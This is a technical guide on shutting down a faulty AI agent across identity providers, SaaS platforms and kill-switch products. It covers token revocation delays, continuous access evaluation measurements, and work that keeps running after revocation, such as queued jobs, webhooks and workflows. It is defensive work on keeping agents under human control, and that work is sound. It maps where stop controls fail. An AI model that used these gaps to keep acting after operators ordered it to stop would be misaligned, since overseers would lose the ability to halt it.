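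Deletion is also hard to reverse. Administrators can restore deleted objects for 30 days. If they restore the blueprint principal before the cleanup begins, its agents are unaffected. After the cleanup, they have to restore each agent identity separately. A firm that deletes a blueprint with 40 agents to stop one of them might have to restore all 40 individually.

The cleanup can confuse investigators too. Each deletion appears in the audit log under an application named "Delete Agent Identities Task", with no application ID. An analyst who sees 40 deletions by an unknown application two days after an incident might think the attacker has returned.

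### Salesforce, Google Workspace and Slack

An administrator can also act on the SaaS platform itself. This is often necessary, because a platform that issues its own tokens may keep accepting them after the identity provider has disabled the agent. The main controls are:

| Action | Salesforce | Google Workspace | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a user's sessions | Remove them on the Session Management page in Setup | Reset the user's sign-in cookies in the Admin console | Reset the member's sessions (on Enterprise plans) |
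| Remove one user's grant | Revoke the app in the list of OAuth apps on the user's record | Remove the app from the connected applications on the user's security page | Revoke the token that the app holds for that member |
| Block an app for everyone | Block it on the OAuth usage page in Setup | Mark it as blocked under API controls | Remove it from the workspace |
| Suspend an account | Freeze or deactivate the user | Suspend the user | Deactivate the member |
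| Stop an agent built on the platform | Deactivate it in the Agentforce builder | Turn it off in Workspace Studio, or turn Studio off for a group of users | Unpublish the workflow, or remove the app that runs it |

Vendors rename and move these settings, and some are available only on certain plans. A firm should try each action on a harmless agent and keep its own written instructions.

In Salesforce, blocking an app cuts off that app for every employee. A firm that uses both Claude and ChatGPT can block one and keep the other only if it has registered them as separate apps, as Salesforce advises.

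A Google Workspace administrator can give an application, such as an agent that serves a whole firm, *domain-wide delegation*, which lets it act for any employee without asking each one for consent. Removing a grant from an employee's account doesn't affect the application's access, because it doesn't rely on individual grants. The administrator has to delete the application's client ID from the list of delegations in the Admin console.

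A Slack app often holds one token for its bot and others for individual members. If an administrator revokes a member's token, the app can no longer act as that member but can still post as the bot. Removing the app from the workspace stops both.

An agent built inside the platform may have no outside client to block. Salesforce's agents for employees, for example, run under the login of whoever is using them. If such an agent misbehaved for 50 people, a firm that stopped it by freezing accounts would have to freeze all 50. Deactivating the agent stops it for everyone and lets the employees keep working.

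Deactivating an agent in an identity provider may not stop it. Okta, for example, can import Agentforce agents into its registry, where an administrator may see one listed beside a Deactivate button, but the entry is only a record of an agent that Salesforce runs. Administrators can't delete imported agents from Okta, and Okta notes that deleting any other agent there doesn't delete it in the provider's application. Deactivating the entry should block access that depends on Okta. It probably won't stop what the agent does inside Salesforce under Salesforce's own permissions, so the team should use the switch in Salesforce.

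### Switches that stop the process or its traffic

All the actions described so far leave the agent's software running. The agent may still send requests, use up paid computing time or try a credential that the team overlooked. Some security products therefore stop the software itself or block its traffic.

CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch aims to do both. According to TechRadar, it stops the agent from executing, prevents it from relaunching on a chosen machine or group of machines, and bars it from the firm's network. Preventing a relaunch matters because many programs restart automatically after a crash, and a killed process can look like a crashed one. At launch, CrowdStrike could stop agents only at its gateway. The same ability was due "soon" on endpoints (laptops, servers and other machines that run its software).

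A switch that kills the agent's process is most useful for agents that are hard to control through their credentials, such as a browser agent on a managed laptop or a coding agent that has found an API key in a file. Killing the process doesn't revoke the key, so if the agent has sent a copy elsewhere, the key will still work from another machine.

An endpoint kill switch can't stop an agent that a SaaS vendor hosts. CrowdStrike's software can kill a process only if it runs on the same machine with enough rights, and Salesforce's customers can't install software on Salesforce's servers. Blocking the agent from the customer's network doesn't help either, because a hosted agent can change records in the same cloud without using that network. The switch also can't stop an outside agent that runs on its own vendor's machines, such as Claude calling the CRM from Anthropic's cloud. Only the company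 that runs the agent can kill its process, so the customer has to use that company's controls or revoke the agent's credentials.

MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch blocks traffic instead. MuleSoft says that an operator can stop a single request, a session, one agent instance or a whole tenant. Its gateway software includes "model proxies", which pass requests between agents and their language models. When an operator quarantines an agent, every proxy blocks its traffic, and other agents in the network reject its requests. Unlike revocation, this cuts the agent off from its model, so it can't choose a next action even if it still holds credentials.

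The switch works only on traffic that the firm has routed through MuleSoft's gateway. If the sales assistant reaches its model through the gateway but calls the CRM directly, a quarantine should stop new decisions, but ordinary code in the runtime could still finish a batch of updates from an earlier model response. If neither connection uses the gateway, the switch has no effect on the assistant.

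MuleSoft argues that operators hesitate less to stop an agent when the stop is easy to reverse. One "Restore" command returns the agent to its state before the stop, and MuleSoft claims that a false alarm then wastes only a few seconds. That seems optimistic, since an analyst still has to establish that the alarm was false. The command restores the agent's state but not the data the agent changed, so the firm would still have to correct any wrong discounts in the CRM. MuleSoft's more useful advice is to practise a stop and a restore on a non-production agent, so that operators have done both before a real incident.

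### Why each agent needs its own identity

Every narrow stop in this section requires the platform or identity provider to distinguish one agent's requests from another's. If ten agents share an account and each makes 20 actions a minute, disabling the account for two hours to stop one of them also blocks 21,600 actions by the other nine. The team might well wait for more evidence before doing that, while the faulty agent keeps working. If each agent has its own identity, the team can stop one on weaker evidence.

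The industry seems to agree on this point. In September 2026, Okta and 11 other vendors, including CrowdStrike, AWS and Google Cloud, formed the Blueprint Alliance to develop a shared design for agent security. According to SC Media, the design treats each agent as a distinct identity with limited access. The vendors would benefit from selling identity management for every agent, so their agreement isn't strong evidence by itself, but the arithmetic above doesn't depend on it.

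Two agents with separate directory identities may still share an Entra blueprint, an Okta authorization server or an API key, and a team that disables the shared part will stop both. A sensible approach is to give agents that can do serious damage their own blueprint and keys, and to let low-risk agents share. The sales assistant can email customers and change prices, so it should have its own.

### An order of action for the sales assistant

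Suppose the sales assistant gets its mail tokens through Entra and its CRM tokens from Salesforce, and that its operator runs the nightly job from a separate scheduler. The security team has decided on a complete stop. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Stop new tokens.** Disable the assistant's agent identity in Entra and block its app in Salesforce. If someone may have stolen the credentials, disable the blueprint as well.
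2. **Revoke existing tokens.** Revoke the assistant's access and refresh tokens on both platforms, where the platform allows it. Some access tokens can't be revoked and will work until they expire.
3. **End sessions.** Close any sessions that the assistant still has, including any in which it acts for an employee.
4. **Suspend scheduled work.** Pause the nightly job in the scheduler, because disabling an identity doesn't remove the job from the calendar.
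5. **Preserve logs.** Export the sign-in and audit logs from Entra, the activity records from Salesforce and the run history from the operator.

The team disables the assistant before revoking its tokens because the assistant can replace a revoked token. If the team revoked the tokens first and took five minutes to find the Disable button, the assistant could get new ones almost immediately and complete up to 100 more actions. The team would then have to revoke the new tokens too.

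If the operator has a command that ends the assistant's run, someone should use it alongside step 1. It may stop the damage sooner, and a failed attempt does little harm. The team should still complete the other steps, since the operator's software might restart the run.

The steps also require different people. An Agent ID Administrator has to disable the identity, a Salesforce administrator has to block the app, and the scheduler may belong to the sales department. Finding these people by phone could easily take longer than all five steps, so the firm should record who can do each one, with a deputy for nights and weekends.

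Preserving logs comes last because it doesn't stop the agent, but a second person can start on it immediately. Nobody should delete the agent, its blueprint or its run history in the meantime. The person saving the logs should write down the exact time of each step so the team can work out which of the agent's actions came after the order to stop.

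## Estimating how long revocation takes

When the firm disables its sales assistant's agent identity, Entra stops issuing tokens to the assistant, but the assistant can keep using any token it already holds. The *revocation delay* is the time from the order to revoke until the platform starts refusing the agent's requests. It can range from a few seconds to more than a day, depending mainly on how the platform checks tokens.

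### Why a revoked token can still work

Many access tokens are *self-contained*. The token lists the account it belongs to, what it permits and when it expires, and the issuer signs it so that nobody can alter it undetected. The platform verifies the signature with the issuer's public key and uses the token's contents to decide whether to allow a request, without contacting the issuer. The platform can therefore still accept a token after the issuer has cancelled it.

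Other tokens are *reference tokens*, random strings that contain no information themselves. The platform has to ask the issuer what such a token permits, and the issuer can reply that the token is no longer valid, so revocation can take effect at the agent's next request.

In an example from *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)*, a blog post by the German security company ERNW, an administrator who suspects an attack disables a user's account and revokes the user's refresh tokens. Because Entra issues self-contained tokens, the attacker's access token still works until it expires, which may be 90 minutes later.

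### Revocation requests and introspection

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), usually called RFC 7009, defines a standard way to end an OAuth token early. An application sends its token back to the issuer, which checks that the token belongs to that application and then invalidates it. The standard requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens.

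The standard suits a person who logs out or uninstalls an app better than it suits a security team. The team usually has neither the agent's token nor the application's credentials, so it would have to ask the agent's operator to send the request. The issuer also returns the same success code for a token it has just revoked and for one that was never valid. If a script sends a mistyped token, it therefore receives a success code while the real token keeps working.

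A revocation request also goes only to the issuer. Entra doesn't accept these requests, and ERNW points out that they would do little for its access tokens even if it did, because a platform that validates tokens locally isn't notified.

*Introspection* solves this problem by having the platform check a token with its issuer. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), also known as RFC 7662, specifies the exchange. The platform sends the issuer the token it has received, and the issuer reports whether the token is "active". If the platform checks at every request, a revoked agent can't complete another action.

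Introspection adds an exchange to every action. A firm with 1,000 agents that each make 20 requests a minute would generate 20,000 lookups a minute, and every request would have to wait for its answer. A platform can reduce the load by reusing each answer for a while, but Richer notes that this comes "at the cost of liveness". If the platform reuses answers for five minutes, the sales assistant could complete up to 100 more actions after the order. Entra doesn't offer introspection either. According to ERNW, Microsoft considers a lookup at every call too expensive and doesn't think it would scale.

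A less demanding option would be a list of revoked tokens that platforms download at intervals, much as browsers have done for revoked website certificates. An internet standards draft proposed such a list, but the draft expired before anyone adopted it.

### Shorter token lifetimes

A firm whose platforms check tokens locally can still limit the delay by making tokens expire sooner. The table lists some current token lifetimes and the number of actions the sales assistant could complete in each if it worked continuously.

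| Token | Lifetime | Actions at 20 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Okta, shortest setting | 5 minutes | 100 |
| Entra, ordinary token | 60 to 90 minutes | 1,200 to 1,800 |
| Auth0, default | 24 hours | 28,800 |
| Entra, longest token with CAE | 28 hours | 33,600 |

These are worst cases, in which the assistant gets a new token just before the order and nothing ends the token early. An order is equally likely to come at any point in a token's life, so the average delay for a token with a fixed lifetime is half the worst case, or 12 hours for a 24-hour token.

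Okta enforces its five-minute minimum token lifetime for AI agents as well as other software. Customers with strict requirements have tried to set shorter lifetimes, and Okta says a lower minimum for agents is on its roadmap. A change to the token lifetime applies to every client of the authorization server, including other agents.

Short lifetimes make agents depend more on the issuer. Over an eight-hour day, an agent needs 96 five-minute tokens or 8 one-hour tokens. A ten-minute outage at the issuer would stop every agent with five-minute tokens and about one in six of those with one-hour tokens. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and called them a "blunt object" that made its services less pleasant and less reliable without removing the risk. Fetching tokens more often may be less of a problem for agents than for people, but the loss of reliability remains.

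Auth0, an identity service that Okta owns, suggests choosing a token's lifetime based on the delay that a firm can accept. In its example, a firm has given a business partner a token valid for a month and then wants to end the contract. Deleting the partner's grant prevents new tokens, but the existing one works until it expires. If the sales assistant's firm could tolerate 200 more actions after an order, it would choose a lifetime of ten minutes.

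### How continuous access evaluation works

Entra has another way to end a token early, called *continuous access evaluation* (CAE). Entra notifies a platform when something important happens to an account, and the platform stops accepting that account's tokens. For a user's token, the process has four steps:

1. An administrator disables the user's account or revokes all their refresh tokens.
2. Entra sends an event to services that support CAE, such as SharePoint.
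3. When the next request arrives, the service checks whether it has received a revocation event for that user. If it has, it refuses the request and tells the application to get a new token.
4. The application returns to Entra, which checks the account again and either demands a new sign-in or refuses.

Entra also sends an event when someone deletes the account or changes its password, when an administrator turns on multifactor authentication for it, and when ID Protection rates the user as high-risk. Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but warns that it may take up to 15 minutes. Rules based on IP addresses take effect immediately.

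CAE avoids a lookup on every request, but developers must build support for it into each service and application. The service must receive and store Entra's events, and the application must handle the refusal of a token that hasn't expired. Other companies can't add support to their own platforms because Microsoft offers no public interface for it. If the sales assistant's CRM comes from another vendor, CAE can't revoke the assistant's CRM tokens.

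Microsoft sells a partial substitute, Global Secure Access, which carries a firm's traffic to its applications. CAE can cut a user's connection to that service, whichever application the user reaches through it. This is unlikely to help with an agent that connects from its own vendor's cloud, because the agent's traffic doesn't pass through Global Secure Access.

Even with CAE, policy changes can be slow to take effect. Microsoft says that changes to Conditional Access policies and group membership can take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange, although it has reduced the delay to two hours in some cases. A team that uses a policy to block users in an emergency should therefore revoke their sessions too.

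### ERNW's tests of Microsoft Entra

ERNW tested how many Microsoft services support CAE and how quickly the main ones respond. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), the white paper behind the blog post, describes the methods and gives every measurement.

#### Coverage

To measure coverage, ERNW used a script to request a token for every Microsoft service on a public list. It obtained tokens for 780 services and checked each token for a marker of CAE support. Encryption made 40 of the tokens unreadable. The marker appeared in 33 of the other 740, or about 4.5 per cent.

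That percentage understates coverage for office work. The 33 include Exchange, SharePoint, several Teams services and Microsoft Graph, the programming interface through which software reaches much of Microsoft 365. An agent that handles mail or files may need only these services. Coverage is weaker for agents that manage a firm's cloud infrastructure, since ERNW found no sign of support in Azure Resource Manager, Azure Key Vault or Azure Storage.

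However, the marker shows only that a service claims support, and ERNW measured revocations at just four services. Dataverse, the database behind Microsoft's business applications, is one of the 33. Microsoft's *Power Platform* (2026), a notice to administrators, gives August 17 as the start of Dataverse's CAE rollout. That is also the date on ERNW's white paper, so some tokens may have had the marker before the service acted on events. The rollout covers people who sign in interactively, so it may not help with an agent that works unattended.

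Even when a service supports Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE), a token used with it may not be protected. ERNW saw Microsoft's own web tools use ordinary tokens with Microsoft Graph. Administrators can filter Entra's sign-in logs to see which sign-ins used CAE. Office 365 for IT Pros did this on its own small tenant and found 38 such sign-ins in 30 days, to only three applications (*Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365*).

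#### Speed

For the speed test, ERNW created one test user and obtained a CAE token for each of the four services. A script tried the token every ten seconds while a tester triggered an event, usually in Entra's admin center. ERNW recorded the time until the service first refused a request. It tested eight kinds of event three times at each service, which gives 96 measurements. The table shows the shortest and longest times for the five events most relevant to stopping an agent.

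| Event | SharePoint | Teams | Microsoft Graph | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account deleted | 10 to 30 s | 20 to 90 s | 10 to 20 s | 40 to 90 s |
| Account disabled | 10 to 30 s | 20 s | 20 s to 2 min | 1 min 50 s to 5 min 10 s |
| All refresh tokens revoked | 20 to 30 s | 10 to 20 s | 50 s to 5 min | 2 min 50 s to 5 min |
| High user risk detected | 2 min 20 s to 3 min 30 s | 2 min 10 s to 2 min 40 s | 2 min 40 s to 5 min | 2 min 50 s to 5 min 20 s |
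| Request from outside the allowed network | At once | At once | At once | At once |

Excluding the network rules, 33 of the 42 measurements at SharePoint and Teams were between 10 and 40 seconds. Most of the exceptions came from the high-risk event, because Entra has to calculate the risk before it can notify the services. Exchange was much slower, with 12 of its 21 measurements at 5 minutes or slightly longer. ERNW noticed the same cluster at Microsoft Graph and suspects that an internal process causes it. The servers may reuse the result of an earlier check for five minutes, but ERNW could not observe the communication between Entra and the services.

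The network rule was fastest because the service can check a request's address against the allowed range by itself. But it didn't revoke the token, which still worked inside the permitted network. The rule may also be unavailable for agents. As of March 2026, a community post from Microsoft listed location conditions among the controls that don't apply to agent identities.

The high-risk event is a poor choice when a team wants to stop an account immediately. When the test user was already at high risk, a new high-risk event had not ended the token after 20 minutes. SharePoint refused the token in all three of ERNW's tests, although Microsoft's documentation states that SharePoint doesn't support user risk events. Explicitly revoking the user's tokens avoids both uncertainties.

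#### Limits of the measurements

Three measurements per case are enough to show that Exchange tends to be slower than SharePoint, but too few to show how often rare long delays occur. Excluding those for network rules, ERNW made 84 measurements, and none exceeded 5 minutes 20 seconds. Even if all 84 were independent and came from the same distribution, longer delays could still occur in about one revocation in 28 without appearing in the sample. A firm should therefore use Microsoft's figure of 15 minutes for planning until it has better data of its own.

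ERNW's measured times also end at the first refused request. In some cases the service accepted later requests with the same token, probably because the revocation reached some of its servers later than others. An agent that keeps trying could therefore complete a few actions after the recorded time.

The tests used only tokens that belonged to a user in one tenant, so they don't show how quickly Entra can stop an agent that works under its own identity.

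### The dispute over 28-hour tokens

Entra can make a CAE token valid for up to 28 hours, compared with 60 to 90 minutes for an ordinary one. Microsoft argues that the longer lifetime makes applications more stable "without affecting security posture", because events can now trigger revocation and expiry matters less.

ERNW considers it contradictory for continuous access evaluation (CAE), a feature that should limit token theft, to make tokens last longer. In its view, the longer lifetime would be justified only if every important event led to immediate revocation. Some events, such as removing a role from a user, aren't on the list of events that trigger revocation. Office 365 for IT Pros agrees that Microsoft's position would be reasonable if all applications and services used CAE, but they don't.

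Graslie argues in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous* that a firm is better off with a long token it can revoke within minutes than with a one-hour token it can't revoke. This is right once a team has ordered a revocation at a service that supports continuous access evaluation (CAE). Exchange, for example, might then refuse the agent after five minutes, while an ordinary token could have lasted another hour.

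ERNW's objection is stronger when nobody has noticed a problem, because no event triggers revocation and the token remains valid. But an agent that can get new tokens would have kept working with one-hour tokens too. The long lifetime matters more if someone has stolen only the access token, or if the firm relies on a policy that Entra checks when it issues a token, since Entra might then apply the policy to the account only once a day instead of about once an hour.

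Only 7 of the 33 CAE tokens that ERNW examined had long lifetimes, of about 21 to 27 hours. These included the tokens for Exchange and Microsoft Graph, the two services that took longest to react. SharePoint's token lasted about 80 minutes.

A firm can restore the usual 60 to 90 minutes by adding a sign-in frequency rule, set to any frequency, to Conditional Access. But Microsoft lists sign-in frequency among the controls that agent identities don't support, so this may work only for users.

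### Does CAE cover agents?

The answer depends on which account Entra issues the token to. When an agent acts for a signed-in employee, Entra issues the token to the employee's account, so the events in ERNW's tests should apply.

An application that works by itself has a *service principal*, the object that represents it in a firm's directory. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* describes a narrower form of CAE for service principals. It covers only requests to Microsoft Graph from line-of-business applications whose developers have added support for it. Entra sends an event when an administrator disables or deletes the service principal, or when ID Protection rates it high-risk. CAE does not cover managed identities, whose credentials Azure manages for the customer.

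Microsoft Graph is an important exception because an application can use it to send mail and change files. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* reports that an administrator can trigger revocation by marking an application as compromised. The team doesn't have to wait for Entra to detect the risk. A Conditional Access policy can then stop the application from getting new tokens.

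How to stop an agent can depend on whose token it is using. *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes an earlier test, from May 2024, in which Michev deleted the service principal of an application through which a user had signed in to Microsoft Graph. The token kept working, although blocking the user eventually revoked it. Microsoft may have changed this since, but a team stopping an agent that acts for an employee shouldn't assume that disabling the agent's service principal revokes the employee's token.

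It is unclear whether CAE covers agent identities. Microsoft calls an agent identity a "special service principal", which might suggest that the rules for service principals apply. But Microsoft's page on CAE for workload identities doesn't mention agent identities, and Compass Security found that they don't sign in like ordinary service principals, because the blueprint obtains their tokens. Microsoft's guide to Conditional Access for agents mentions CAE as one reason for rechecking policies, but the passage also concerns agents that act for users, so it doesn't settle the question.

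| How the agent works | CAE coverage |
|---|---|
| For a signed-in employee | User events, at services that support CAE |
| As an ordinary application | Microsoft Graph only, for supported line-of-business applications |
| With a managed identity | None |
| With an agent identity | Not clearly documented |

Until Microsoft clarifies whether disabling an agent identity invalidates its existing tokens, a firm should assume that they stay valid for their full lifetime. The firm can check this on each service by having a test agent read the same record every ten seconds, disabling the agent, and noting the time of its last successful request.

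### Carrying a revocation from one company to another

Salesforce issues the sales assistant's CRM tokens, but it isn't automatically notified when the assistant is disabled in Entra. Some newer standards could transmit that notice between companies.

The Shared Signals Framework, from the OpenID Foundation, defines how one company reports security events to another. The sender puts each event in a signed message, then either delivers it to an address the receiver has supplied or holds it for the receiver to collect at intervals. The framework's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the content of specific events, such as a revoked session. The receiving company still decides what to do with the report.

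IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026) describes a web request that an identity provider sends to an application to revoke a user's tokens. The request identifies the user, so the identity provider doesn't need copies of the tokens, which RFC 7009 requires. A security team could disable a user's account in one place and have each connected application revoke its own tokens for that user.

Support is uneven. Microsoft based CAE on CAEP but doesn't let other companies connect their platforms to CAE. Okta's Universal Logout uses the Global Token Revocation approach for applications that have built the necessary endpoint. The Global Token Revocation specification was still an Internet-Draft in February 2026, and such drafts expire after six months unless renewed. So a firm has to ask each SaaS vendor which events and requests its platform accepts, and whether they work for agents' accounts as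 well as people's.

The estimate should also include how long the platform takes to act. If a vendor collects revocation events every five minutes and its servers accept self-contained tokens for another hour, the total delay can be 65 minutes. An event may also fail to arrive, so sending one doesn't prove that access has ended.

### Calculating how many actions an agent completes

A firm can combine the delays in one formula:

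N = r × (log delay + decision time + revocation delay)

N is the number of actions that the agent completes after it starts to go wrong, and r is the number of actions it completes per minute. The log delay is the time before evidence reaches the team, and the decision time is how long the team takes to order a stop.

Suppose the sales assistant makes 20 actions a minute, its records arrive after 5 minutes, and an analyst needs 10 minutes to decide. The assistant completes 20 × (5 + 10) = 300 actions before anyone gives the order. The revocation delay determines the rest:

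| Revocation delay | Where it might occur | Actions after the order | Total | Share completed before the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | A user's token at SharePoint or Teams | 13 | 313 | 96% |
| 5 minutes | A user's token at Exchange, or a five-minute Okta token | 100 | 400 | 75% |
| 15 minutes | Microsoft's stated maximum for CAE | 300 | 600 | 50% |
| 60 to 90 minutes | An ordinary Entra token that nothing ends early | 1,200 to 1,800 | 1,500 to 2,100 | 14% to 20% |
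| 24 hours | An Auth0 token with the default lifetime | 28,800 | 29,100 | 1% |

With a revocation delay of 40 seconds, making revocation instant would prevent only 13 actions, while cutting the analyst's decision time from 10 minutes to 5 would prevent 100. With a delay of 90 minutes, the faster decision would still prevent 100 actions, but switching to five-minute tokens would prevent 1,700. A firm should find out how long its revocation takes before it buys faster detection or a faster kill switch.

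An estimate of revocation time should start when someone decides to stop the agent. ERNW's measurements start later, when the tester triggered the event. If the team needs ten minutes to reach a Salesforce administrator by phone, the sales assistant completes another 200 actions before revocation begins.

The formula assumes a constant rate, but an agent may speed up, wait for a reply or retry refused requests. The revocation delay can also differ between platforms, so the firm should calculate the number of further actions separately for each one. Suppose the assistant makes 12 changes a minute in the CRM, where the firm has measured a delay of an hour, and sends 8 emails a minute, with a measured delay of five minutes. After the order, it would make 720 more changes to the CRM and send 40 more emails.

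Counting the 15 minutes before the stop order, the assistant changed 900 records and sent 160 emails. Restoring the records could take the firm days, and the assistant had sent 120 of the emails before the order.

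## Finding what keeps running after the credentials are revoked

Suppose the sales assistant wrote emails with the wrong price to 400 customers one afternoon and scheduled them with a mailing service for 8 o'clock the next morning. Even if the revocation delay has passed and every platform now rejects the assistant's requests, the customers could still receive the emails, because the mailing service sends them without checking the assistant's token again.

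A platform normally checks a token when a request arrives, so revoking the token doesn't stop work that the platform has already accepted or work that runs with another credential.

### Six routes to check

The table lists the main coverage gaps, with a typical example of each and a place to look for it.

| Route | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Requests already accepted | The agent uploads 3,000 record changes as one import, and the CRM works through them over the next hour | The CRM's list of import jobs, filtered by the account that submitted them |
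| Queued and scheduled jobs | An email is due to go out tomorrow morning, or a job updates old deals every night | The mailing service's scheduled messages, the CRM's job list, and any scheduler outside both |
| Webhooks | The CRM sends every new lead to an address that the agent registered | The platform's list of webhooks and its log of deliveries |
| Tokens issued to sub-agents | A pricing agent updates deals on the first agent's behalf | The token issuer's log, and the pricing agent's own sign-ins |
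| Connections to other platforms | The CRM creates invoices in the accounting system with a credential of its own | The CRM's stored connections, and the automations that use them |
| Workflows under their creator's credentials | An automated workflow sends reminders from a sales manager's mailbox | The list of workflows, with the connection that each step uses |

A *webhook* is a standing instruction for a platform to send a message to a certain address whenever some event happens. It can leak data as well as trigger actions. After its credentials are revoked, the agent can't read the CRM, but the CRM may keep sending it the name and phone number of every new customer, because the agent doesn't need a token to receive them.

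The platforms' lists of current jobs, webhooks and connections are a better starting point than the audit logs, because they include old objects that still work. Searching the logs for everything the agent's identity created may miss some of these. If the agent acted as an employee, the logs may give only the employee's name. The agent may also have registered a webhook eight months ago, which the logs won't show if the firm keeps them for only six.

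Platforms differ in which of these routes they close automatically. One CRM might cancel an account's scheduled jobs when an administrator deactivates it, while another keeps running them. A firm can check this before an incident by having a test agent create one harmless object of each kind, then deactivating the agent's account and seeing what still runs.

### Workflows that use someone else's connection

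The last route can be confusing in Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for automating work across applications. Collab365's *Shared Power Automate flows can still die* explains that each action in a workflow, or "flow", runs under a connection that someone has authorized. Adding a co-owner to the flow doesn't move those connections to another account. Collab365 warns that a useful flow may stop when its maker's account is disabled, even though colleagues can still edit it.

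A security team has the opposite problem. Suppose the sales assistant created a flow whose last step sends email through the sales manager's connection. That connection still works after the team disables the assistant, so the flow could keep sending customers email under the manager's name.

Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* calls a flow without a valid owner "orphaned". An orphaned flow can fail if its connections belong to the departed owner's account, which implies that a flow using other people's connections may keep running. Even a flow that depends on the departed owner's account may run until its connection next needs to renew its sign-in.

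Administrators can find orphaned flows, whose owners have left the company, in the Power Platform admin center or with PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting tool. azurecurve's *New Functionality In Microsoft Power Automate 2024 Wave 2* (2024) describes Microsoft's plan for a list showing each orphaned flow's last owner and the number of days since it last ran, with an option to turn it off. If a flow ran today and the team disabled its owner's account yesterday, disabling the account did not stop the flow. The list would miss a flow that an agent built while acting for someone who still works at the company.

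### A queued job after three successful stops

An agent's work can still take effect after a team has cancelled its task, revoked its token and watched its process exit. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example.

In the example, the agent puts a message in a durable queue, which keeps its messages if a machine fails, and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The team then carries out all three stops successfully. But the queue accepted the message before the first one, so a worker on another machine can still pick it up and complete the reservation.

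Cancelling a task, revoking a token and ending a process can all succeed while an agent's work continues. A confirmed cancellation means only that a service accepted the request or tried to cancel the work. Under MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which agents hand each other tasks, cancellation is cooperative and doesn't guarantee that the underlying work has ended. After revocation, the issuer no longer honours one token, but the worker may not need that token. A process exit shows only that one program on one machine has ended.

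Zhu and Wang call the state the team wants *authorization quiescence*. A permission is quiescent when it can't cause any new effect and the team can account for everything that platforms accepted under it earlier. Quiescence doesn't undo earlier effects, and other agents may still be working under their own permissions.

Reaching this state takes more than revoking tokens. The team first makes a "cut", which retires the permission at its source so that nobody can issue new authority from it. Each platform where the agent's work could take effect then installs a "fence", a rule that refuses anything relying on the retired permission. Unlike an ordinary token check, the fence applies at the last decision before the work takes effect, however long ago the agent submitted it. For the 400 emails, the mailing service would check at 8 a.m. whether the permission behind them was still valid.

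The platforms also have to account for work they accepted before the fence and for messages travelling between them. If the CRM checks its outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and the mailing service checks its incoming queue just before the message arrives, both can correctly find an empty queue and miss the message. Zhu and Wang therefore give each message its own identifier, so that someone can trace every message sent and confirm that the other platform accepted or refused it, or that it expired.

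#### Three verdicts

The evidence can lead to one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Complete evidence shows that the permission can't cause anything new | Every platform has a fence, and nothing is unaccounted for |
| Not quiescent | The team has found something that is still live | An import has 1,800 changes left to make |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory | A vendor hasn't replied |

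A single live job is enough to make the verdict "not quiescent", even if other evidence is missing. An "indeterminate" verdict doesn't become "quiescent" just because time passes without activity. A job that runs for ten minutes every night is inactive for the other 23 hours and 50 minutes, so an hour without activity is weak evidence that it's gone.

#### The test suite

Zhu and Wang tested their design in 17 small cases on local software. In the most informative ones, a worker had already scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it:

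| What the test did | Cases | Did the late action take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Yes, in both |
| Made the cut but installed no fence | 1 | Yes |
| Made the cut and installed a fence | 2 | No |
| The same, with a restart or an out-of-date process | 2 | No |

The scheduled action was the same each time, so the fence must account for the difference. Other cases tested whether the verdicts were correct. For example, two cases with missing evidence correctly came out as indeterminate. All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified, and a separate checking program produced the same results. It also rejected all 44 records that they had altered to hide a violation.

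These results show that the software follows its design. They can't show how any real SaaS platform behaves, because the tests contacted no outside service and the "actions" were only entries in a local record. Zhu and Wang didn't test token revocation or process exit, and rely on formal argument for both. That seems acceptable, since the counterexample needs only a queue that doesn't recheck the original token.

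#### Platforms that nobody can certify as stopped

Suppose a vendor's platform accepts an import and replies "received". The customer can't query the platform for pending jobs or install a fence against them, and the jobs have no expiry time. The platform sends no confirmation when a job ends, so the customer can't tell whether the import has finished or is still scheduled to run at midnight.

No analysis of what the customer sees, however careful, can tell these two cases apart. A team that declared the agent stopped would be right in the first case and wrong in the second. Zhu and Wang prove a general version of this and conclude that the only sound verdict for such a platform is "indeterminate".

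With a reliable query, the team could see the waiting job. A fence would block it, and with an enforced expiry time the team would at least know when the danger ends. A firm can ask a vendor about these features before it connects an agent. If the vendor offers none of them, the team may still be able to isolate the platform during an incident, for example by cutting its connection to the accounting system.

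The larger practical difficulty is that quiescence covers only the platforms and routes on the team's list, so a webhook nobody knows about won't be fenced. The full method also requires SaaS vendors to build fences and supply signed evidence, and Zhu and Wang don't report that any vendor does. For now, a customer can use the verdicts to avoid closing an incident too early, but shouldn't expect a certificate.

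### Actions that finish after a cancellation

Even before a job reaches a queue, the software that runs the agent may fail to stop an action already in progress. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. In each one, at least one setup let an action take effect after the framework had reported the cancellation. The results were more mixed for timeouts, which should end an action that takes too long.

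| Framework | After a cancellation | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Late action in one of two setups | Late action |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late action | No late action |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late action in one of two setups | Late action |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Late action in one of two setups | No late action, and the framework rejects timeouts that it couldn't enforce |
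| CrewAI | Late action | The timeout appears only after the action has taken effect |
| LangGraph.js | Late action | Late action |

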